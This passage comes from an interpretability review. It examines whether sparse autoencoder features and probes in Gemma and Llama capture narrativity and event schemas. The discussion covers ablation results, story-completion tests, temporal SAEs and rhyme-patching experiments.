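Removing the event features lowered the event sequencing rating more than it lowered the other two ratings. But removing the agency features lowered event sequencing even more, by 1.96 points compared with 1.55 in Gemma and by 2.02 compared with 1.59 in Llama. Gemma's agency group is almost twice as large as its event group, which might explain the difference in that model, but Llama's two groups are nearly the same size. Liu and colleagues conclude that the groups only partly match the ratings and cannot be controlled independently.

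One reason may be that the groups respond to much the same texts. In Llama's output, the activity of the event features had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rating for event sequencing and 0.82 with the rating for agency. The agency features had the same correlation with agency. The ratings also tend to fall together, because a story that has turned into an explanation has no central character and no one taking action.

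A low rating for event sequencing doesn't mean that the model can no longer put events in order. The explanation of how to repair a bicycle scored 2.5, while the original story scored 5, but an explanation that begins with the first step may still give every step in the right order.

### Choosing the right ending

*A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016) introduced a test in which a system reads four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. In one example, John admits to a woman at work that he has been acting silly to make her like him. In the right ending she gives him a second chance, and in the wrong one he is happy about being rejected. Liu and colleagues used 1,511 such stories in each of four languages and checked which ending the model assigned a higher probability per token.

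The table shows the change in accuracy after removing the selected SAE features, in percentage points relative to random sets of the same size.

| Test | Gemma-2-2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Story completion, English | −9.1 | −6.4 |
| Story completion, Russian | −7.6 | −0.7 |
| Story completion, Chinese | −5.0 | +0.2 |
| Story completion, Hindi | −5.3 | −1.2 |
| Questions about personal blog stories | −2.8 | −1.6 |
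| Science questions | +2.6 | −0.3 |

Removing the features made Gemma significantly worse at story completion in all four languages, but made Llama significantly worse only in English. The features were selected using only English passages, but Gemma's can't be responding only to English words, because removing them also impaired story completion in the other languages.

The difference between the models may come from their SAEs. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed features that respond to a single word. When they removed features from Llama Scope, the SAEs that Liu and colleagues used for Llama, the word almost always returned to near its previous rank among the model's predictions. The model compensated less well for the removal of features from Gemma Scope, the SAEs used for Gemma. Llama could therefore have components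 for stories in Russian that removing Llama Scope features doesn't disable.

The science questions were a control for general damage. Gemma and Llama each lost only half a point on them, and Gemma lost more than that when random features were removed, so the ablation didn't make the models worse at everything. But the models answer the science questions by choosing a letter from A to D, while story completion compares the probabilities of whole sentences. Removing features that help predict ordinary sentences of any kind might hurt story completion without affecting the choice of a letter. The questions about blog stories are a fairer comparison with the science questions because they also require a letter, and the models lost much less on them than on story completion.

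The story test can often be passed without following the story, because the right and wrong endings differ in style. In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier to choose the right ending in the original English test without reading the first four sentences. It was correct 72.4% of the time. People had written the wrong endings with fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates". The ablation lowered Gemma's accuracy from 82.7% to 71.1%, about what the classifier achieved from style alone. Unlike the classifier, a language model has no labeled endings to learn these differences from, but it might still tend to favor the style of the right endings. The ablation could have weakened that tendency as well as Gemma's ability to follow the story.

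The test also isn't fully independent of how the features were selected. The selection passages include 976 from the ROC collection of five-sentence stories, and the ending test is based on the same collection. Some features may respond to this particular kind of short English story.

### Periods and sentence length

Neuronpedia, an online database of SAE features, has automatically generated descriptions of nearly all the selected features. Many sound relevant to stories, with "action" appearing in 23% of the descriptions and "emotional" in 12%. But some of the features with the strongest correlations have descriptions like "punctuation and sentence endings", including a Gemma feature with a correlation of 0.86 and a similar Llama feature with 0.81. Three Gemma features with almost the same description fell into three different groups, for agency, events and world building.

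A feature that responds only to periods could correlate with narrativity because of sentence length. *Variation of sentence length across time and genre* (Rudnicka, 2018) cites an average of 27 words per sentence in late twentieth-century scientific prose. Schwartz and colleagues found an average of 11 words in the final sentence of the ROC stories. If these figures are typical, a feature with the value 1 at each period and 0 elsewhere would average 1/11 per word in the stories and 1/27 in the scientific texts, a ratio of about 2.5.

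The ablation doesn't rule out this explanation. Removing such a feature would mainly damage predictions around the ends of sentences. Stories have more sentence endings per word, so their average loss would rise more.

Position in the text could cause a similar problem. All the passages have five sentences, so those with longer sentences are longer overall. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the source of the GPT-2 SAEs, reports that one of the two most frequently active features in a middle layer is stronger later in a text and the other earlier. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes other features that respond to the beginnings of sentences and paragraphs. A passage's length and layout can affect the average activity of all these features.

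Word classes are also a good guide to whether a text is a story. Piper and Bagga's classifier, trained only on word classes and not punctuation, scored 0.87 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses. A feature that responds to a word class common in stories could therefore pass the selection.

The descriptions may be wrong or incomplete. A feature active at periods could also carry information about the sentence that just ended, which is where Wu and colleagues took their hidden states. Punctuation also seems unlikely to explain why a story about a bicycle turns into advice on repairing one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models rely on both narrative structure and surface regularities. To find out how much each contributes, they could remove the punctuation features separately, or select features using stories and other texts with matching sentence lengths.

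### Equal numbers, unequal activity

The random sets have the same number of components as the selected sets, but they may be much less active, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. In GPT-2's SAEs, only 32 of about 32,000 features per layer are active at any token, so a feature is active at 0.1% of tokens on average. A random set of 695 features, the number selected for GPT-2, therefore averages about 0.7 active features per token. For Gemma, where roughly 100 of 16,000 features per layer are active, a random set of 2,529 averages about 15.

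The selected features are probably active more often. A feature has the same value in every passage where it is inactive, so being inactive in most passages limits its rank correlation with narrativity. To reach a correlation of 0.5, it has to be active in at least about 9% of passages.

Features also differ greatly in how much they matter when active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that removing one of the 50 top-ranked features in GPT-2 raised the loss by 0.097 on average. After the study excluded 2.3% of the features from the ranking, the average for the new top 50 was 0.013. A small random set could easily miss most of the influential features. Liu and colleagues left the first token alone because activity there is often extreme, and this may reduce the problem.

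A stricter control would match the size of the change. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, a study of whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. They removed features that were active both with and without the written reasoning. Removing other active features whose combined contribution was about as large had almost no effect on the answers. Removing an equal number of the most active features, whatever these represented, had a slightly larger effect than removing the features under study. Their models included Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs from the same families, so the same controls should be feasible for stories.

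The size of the change alone can't explain why Gemma lost so much accuracy on stories and so little on science questions. But an equally large change to features common in everyday prose, whether or not it tells a story, might produce the same pattern.

### Stories in general and one sequence of events

Even if better controls confirmed every result, they would show only that the selected features respond to stories in general, which is a weaker finding than showing that they encode an event schema. Such a feature could be equally active when Maya buys a cheese roll, when a ship sinks and when a dragon wakes up. One Gemma feature, for "sentences containing significant chronological or sequential events", has a correlation of 0.71 with event sequencing. It may indicate that events follow one another in time, but not which events they are or whether they come in their usual order. *NarraBench*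 (2025), a classification of tests of narrative understanding, lists "What is the narrative schema?" separately from questions about what happened and what caused it.

Even the rating for event sequencing can't distinguish between two orders of the same events. A story can score 5 whether the sailor pays before or after he eats, because "then" fits between the events in either order.

The selection method would also tend to exclude a feature that responds to one particular schema. Suppose 2% of the passages are about buying and eating food, and a feature is active in all of these and no others. Even if those passages were the most story-like of all, the feature's correlation with narrativity could not exceed about 0.24, far below the 0.5 threshold. Gemma or Llama might have such a feature, and this experiment would have missed it.

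The same ablations could still test for schemas if the test stories were different. After the sailor pays at a stall where customers pay before eating, a model that uses the schema should give "he eats his noodles" a higher probability than "he walks away". At a stall where customers pay after eating, it should favor "he walks away". If removing the event features made the model favor the same ending at both stalls, while its sentences stayed fluent, that would be evidence that the features help it track the order of events. If the model still favored the right ending at each stall but told the story with less suspense or fewer characters, the features would matter for narrativity and not for this schema.

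## Whether current tools can find patterns that span sentences

Maya's visit to the bakery takes more than twenty tokens to describe, but an SAE and most of the probes described so far use only one hidden state at a time. That may be enough if the state at "grins" contains a summary of the whole visit. But the schema might instead consist of how the hidden state changes from one event to the next, and then no single state would reveal it.

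### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a hidden state x into a long list z of feature activities, and a decoder, which adds up the features' contributions to reconstruct x. Training adjusts both parts to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = (1/T) × sum over T tokens of (|x − Dz|² + λR(z)).

D contains the directions of all the features, so Dz is the reconstruction and |x − Dz|² is its squared error. The penalty R(z), weighted by λ, is usually the sum of the activities and keeps most features at zero. Many newer SAEs limit the number of active features instead.

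Suppose x = (2, 1) and λ = 0.5. Two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct x perfectly with activities of 2 and 1, for a penalty of 0.5 × (2 + 1) = 1.5. A single unit-length feature pointing toward (2, 1) does so with an activity of about 2.24, for a penalty of about 1.12. Training therefore tends to give a combination its own feature if it often occurs at one token. The penalty doesn't similarly favor a feature that links a payment at one token with a bite at another, unless the later hidden state reflects both.

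An SAE's training loss adds up a separate term for each token, so the order of the tokens makes no difference. If researchers computed the hidden states for a million stories and then shuffled them all together, an SAE would learn essentially the same features.

### Splitting a hidden state into predictable and novel parts

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that minimizing this loss amounts to finding the most probable feature activities, assuming that activities at different tokens are independent. The loss also assumes that the number of features a hidden state needs does not depend on its position in the text.

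Hidden states from Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B fit neither assumption. They varied along more independent directions at later positions, which suggests that the models accumulate information as they process text. The preceding 500 hidden states together accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the current one, while 500 random directions would account for about 22% in Gemma and 12% in Llama.

An ordinary SAE can still find lasting patterns, because its training assumes independence but does not enforce it. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) found that after a feature of an ordinary SAE becomes active, later hidden states still point partly in its direction. This effect faded more slowly in real documents than in sequences of sentences from different documents. The features that Liu and colleagues linked to narrativity also came from ordinary SAEs.

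Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative, temporal feature analysis, which splits each hidden state into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention layer builds the predictable part as a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. An ordinary SAE encodes the novel part, which is the only part with a limit on active features. When Maya pays for her roll, for example, the predictable part might reflect that she is in a bakery and the novel part that she has just paid.

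The researchers tried this on a children's story in which a baby goes to a shop, finds a case full of jewels and wraps it up to show his parents. When they compared every pair of tokens, the predictable parts formed blocks of similar tokens that roughly matched the story's events, while ordinary SAE features mostly grouped repetitions of the same word, such as "and". They then had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clear event boundaries. The predictable parts of two tokens were much more similar when the tokens belonged to the same event. Ordinary SAE features generally showed little similarity between tokens, whether or not they belonged to the same event.

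Distance could explain part of this result. Two tokens in the same event are usually close together, so their predictable parts are averages over nearly the same earlier text. These parts might be similar even in a text without events. To control for this, researchers could compare pairs of tokens equally far apart, some within an event and some across a boundary. Event boundaries can also coincide with other changes, as in one example story that moves from two girls looking at the stars to several lines of Python code.

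More importantly for schemas, these comparisons are all within a single story. They can show where one event ends and the next begins, but not whether Maya's purchase and the sailor's have anything in common.

Lubana and colleagues also tested sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is unexpectedly a verb. The predictable parts for the subject and the verb were about as similar as in unambiguous sentences such as "The sailors man the boat". They take this as evidence that the predictable part tracks the correct structure. But a code that didn't depend on the grammar of either sentence could give the same result.

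The researchers leave interventions on stories to future work, but they did intervene in a simpler task. Gemma read a random walk through a network of nine words, in which only linked words could follow each other. The researchers replaced the predictable pattern at the last word with the one for another word. For four of the nine words, this shifted the model's predictions toward the other word's neighbors. The same change with ordinary SAE features did not work. The predictable pattern can therefore carry information about which words follow which, at least when the text supplies hundreds of examples.

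### Training features to last

Another approach is to reward features directly for staying active. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserved 20% of an SAE's features for high-level information and added a term to the loss for them:

−log [exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + sum of exp(s) over other texts)].

Here s₁ is the cosine similarity between feature activities at a token and at the one before it, and each other s compares the token with one from another text. With one other text, similarities of 0.9 to the preceding token and 0.1 to the token from the other text give a loss of 0.37. If the two similarities are equal, the loss is 0.69. The loss is therefore lower when features stay the same within a text and differ between texts.

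When the researchers applied the SAE to exam questions, the high-level features grouped tokens by subject, and the remaining features grouped them more by word class. In a passage that joined Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and the Bhagavad Gita, the most active high-level features changed at the boundaries between the texts.

This reward works better for topics than for event schemas. A feature for food can stay active from the bakery door to Maya's grin, while a feature for paying has to switch off when she starts to eat. The remaining 80% of features could still represent the separate steps, but the loss doesn't encourage them to represent the order of those steps.

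Luo and colleagues let training decide how long each feature should last. If a is a feature's activity at the current token, its lasting value h becomes

new h = λ × old h + (1 − λ) × a,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that training sets separately for each feature. Without new activity, a feature with λ = 0.5 retains 0.1% of its value after ten tokens, and one with λ = 0.9 retains 35%. Most features turned out to be short-lived. But a probe on the longest-lasting features could identify the current subject of a text nearly as well as a probe on features chosen with the help of subject labels.

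The SAE itself stores h, so information in h may no longer be in the model's hidden state. To test whether the model uses the features, Luo and colleagues asked Gemma-2-2B whether an earlier passage contained a malicious instruction, and pushed its hidden state along the directions of long-lasting features. This affected the answer more than pushing along directions from ordinary SAEs. This is evidence that long-lasting features can affect a model's judgment, but not that any of them encodes a sequence of events.

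In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave SAEs more text at once by having them encode the average hidden state of a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. One version reconstructs this average. In a random sample of its features, 34.8% represented a concept that no simple rule about wording could explain, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary SAE. This version also detected 66% of passages in which a model changed its plan while reasoning, even without giveaway words such as "wait", while ordinary SAEs detected under 5%.

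But if one passage covers a whole visit to the bakery, the average keeps only the information about event order that the individual states already contain.

Wang and colleagues train a second version of the SAE to predict neighboring passages in both directions, the later from the earlier and the earlier from the later. A shared topic helps with both predictions. Training an SAE to predict only the following passage would more strongly favor representing the order of events.

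### Finding chunks without labels

Wu and colleagues found their story pattern by averaging over labeled examples, but they also developed a method that needs no labels, unsupervised chunk discovery. It learns a dictionary of typical hidden states by minimizing

loss = −(1/M) × sum over M hidden states of (highest cosine similarity to any entry).

If a hidden state has similarities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 to three entries, the method uses only the entry at 0.7, and training turns that entry further toward the hidden state. The method therefore groups hidden states that point in roughly the same direction. The researchers trained a dictionary of 2,000 entries for each layer of Llama 3 while the model processed Jane Austen's *Emma*.

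In the tenth layer, the similarity between a hidden state and its best-matching entry was typically around 0.5. At that similarity, the entry's direction accounts for only 25% (0.5²) of the hidden state's squared length.

Wu and colleagues then checked whether the entries corresponded to word classes. Some matched closely, including one for possessives, and the correlations were strongest in the early layers. But the researchers reported the best of 2,000 entries for each class, which makes a high correlation more likely to occur by chance. The possessive entry may simply respond to the token "'s".

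This method did not recover an event schema, and the setup made that unlikely. Llama processed *Emma* one sentence at a time, so no hidden state could reflect an event from an earlier sentence. Each hidden state also has only one best entry, so an entry for a step such as paying would have to match better than entries for verbs or punctuation. Like the ordinary SAE loss, this loss ignores token order.

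Researchers could instead look for recurring series of entries, as Wu and colleagues did with small recurrent networks. But an exact series would probably not recur across the bakery and market stories, because they differ in wording and number of tokens.

Wu and colleagues also compared their labeled averages with features from an existing SAE, and the averages were generally better at detecting a concept. But the concepts were the words "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake", and both the training and test texts were about cheesecake. The comparison also favored the averages because they could draw on many neurons, while each SAE feature had to detect the word on its own. A word occupies one place in a text, so the result is weak evidence about which method would work better for a schema. Researchers could find out by testing both methods on the food stories and allowing the SAE to combine several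 features.

### Where control passes to the line break

Wu and colleagues looked for their schema at the ends of sentences, as several other studies did for contradictions, emotions and upcoming events. There is some evidence that models gather information there. In the ICLR 2026 version of *Priors in Time*, Lubana and colleagues report that the predictable part at a punctuation mark resembles the text on both sides, even when the two sides don't resemble each other. Luo and colleagues found that long-lasting features become active unusually often at punctuation and conjunctions, and short-lived ones at nouns.

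But a probe may find information at a position where the model doesn't use it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tests this with rhyming couplets. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and a line break, a model might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night". To choose "night", it has to use the sound of "fright", which it could get from the word itself or from a hidden state at the line break.

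In the largest model from each of three families, a linear probe predicted the coming rhyme much better from the hidden state at the line break than from the first words of the second line. The researchers then patched in hidden states from a line ending in another word, such as "fear", and counted how often the model's second line rhymed with that word instead. The table gives the results of patching every layer at one position.

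| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. When researchers patched one layer at a time, patches at the last word stopped working well around layer 30, and patches at the line break began to work, reaching a 63% success rate at layer 33. Five attention heads carried most of the information from the last word to the line break. Transferring only what these heads had picked up from the last word changed the rhyme in 57% of completions.

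The patching experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. However, Ma and Rui found the same difference between the three large models when they steered the models with average activity from ten groups of rhymes.

A rhyme depends on one earlier word, while an event schema depends on several events, so models may handle the two differently. Still, the experiment suggests that studies that look only at sentence ends could miss a schema. In a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, the size that Wu and colleagues used for their stories, patches at the line break never changed the rhyme. Researchers would therefore need to test for a schema at several positions and repeat the search in each new model.

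### Four forms an event schema could take

Researchers also have to decide what form of pattern to look for. The table compares four forms that the schema of buying and eating food could take. They overlap, since every SAE feature has a direction, but they lead to different predictions.

| Unit | What the bakery and market stories should share | What an intervention should do | What would count against it |
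|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron set | The same neurons return to nearly the same values at the same step | Setting only these neurons to their values for "eaten" makes the character react next | The values depend on the food or the setting |
| Direction | The hidden state moves along one line as the visit proceeds | A larger push along the line makes a later step more likely | The push changes the topic but not the step |
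| SAE feature | The same feature switches on at the same step | Removing the feature makes the right next step less likely | Buying rolls and buying noodles activate unrelated features |
| Path over time | The hidden state changes in the same way from step to step | Transferring the change from "bought" to "eaten" makes the story skip the meal | Stories with the events in another order show the same changes |

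A path through hidden states can recur even if none of the individual states do. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. In Maya's story it is (1, 4) when she buys the roll and (3, 5) when she eats it. In the sailor's story it is (6, 1) when he buys the noodles and (8, 2) when he eats them. The hidden states for the two purchases are far apart, so averaging them with a small tolerance would keep no neurons. But in both stories the state changes by (2, 1) between buying and eating.

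A probe along this shared direction would have trouble too. The dot product of each state with (2, 1) goes from 6 to 11 in Maya's story and from 13 to 18 in the sailor's. No single threshold separates buying from eating, because the sailor scores higher when he buys than Maya does when she eats. Subtracting each story's starting value would solve this, but a probe that receives one hidden state at a time can't do that.

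Paths are also easy to misread. The hidden state might change by (2, 1) with each added sentence, whatever happens in it. To rule this out, the predicted change would have to follow the event rather than the sentence number in stories that tell the same events in two sensible orders.

Stories also differ in length, so researchers would have to match them event by event, as Baldassano and colleagues did with brain activity. They could label the moments of buying, eating and reacting in each story, fit all four kinds of pattern to the stories about food, and test them on stories about boots. If the changes between steps were the only pattern that carried over to the boot stories, a search for a fixed set of neurons or a single SAE feature would miss a schema that the model has.
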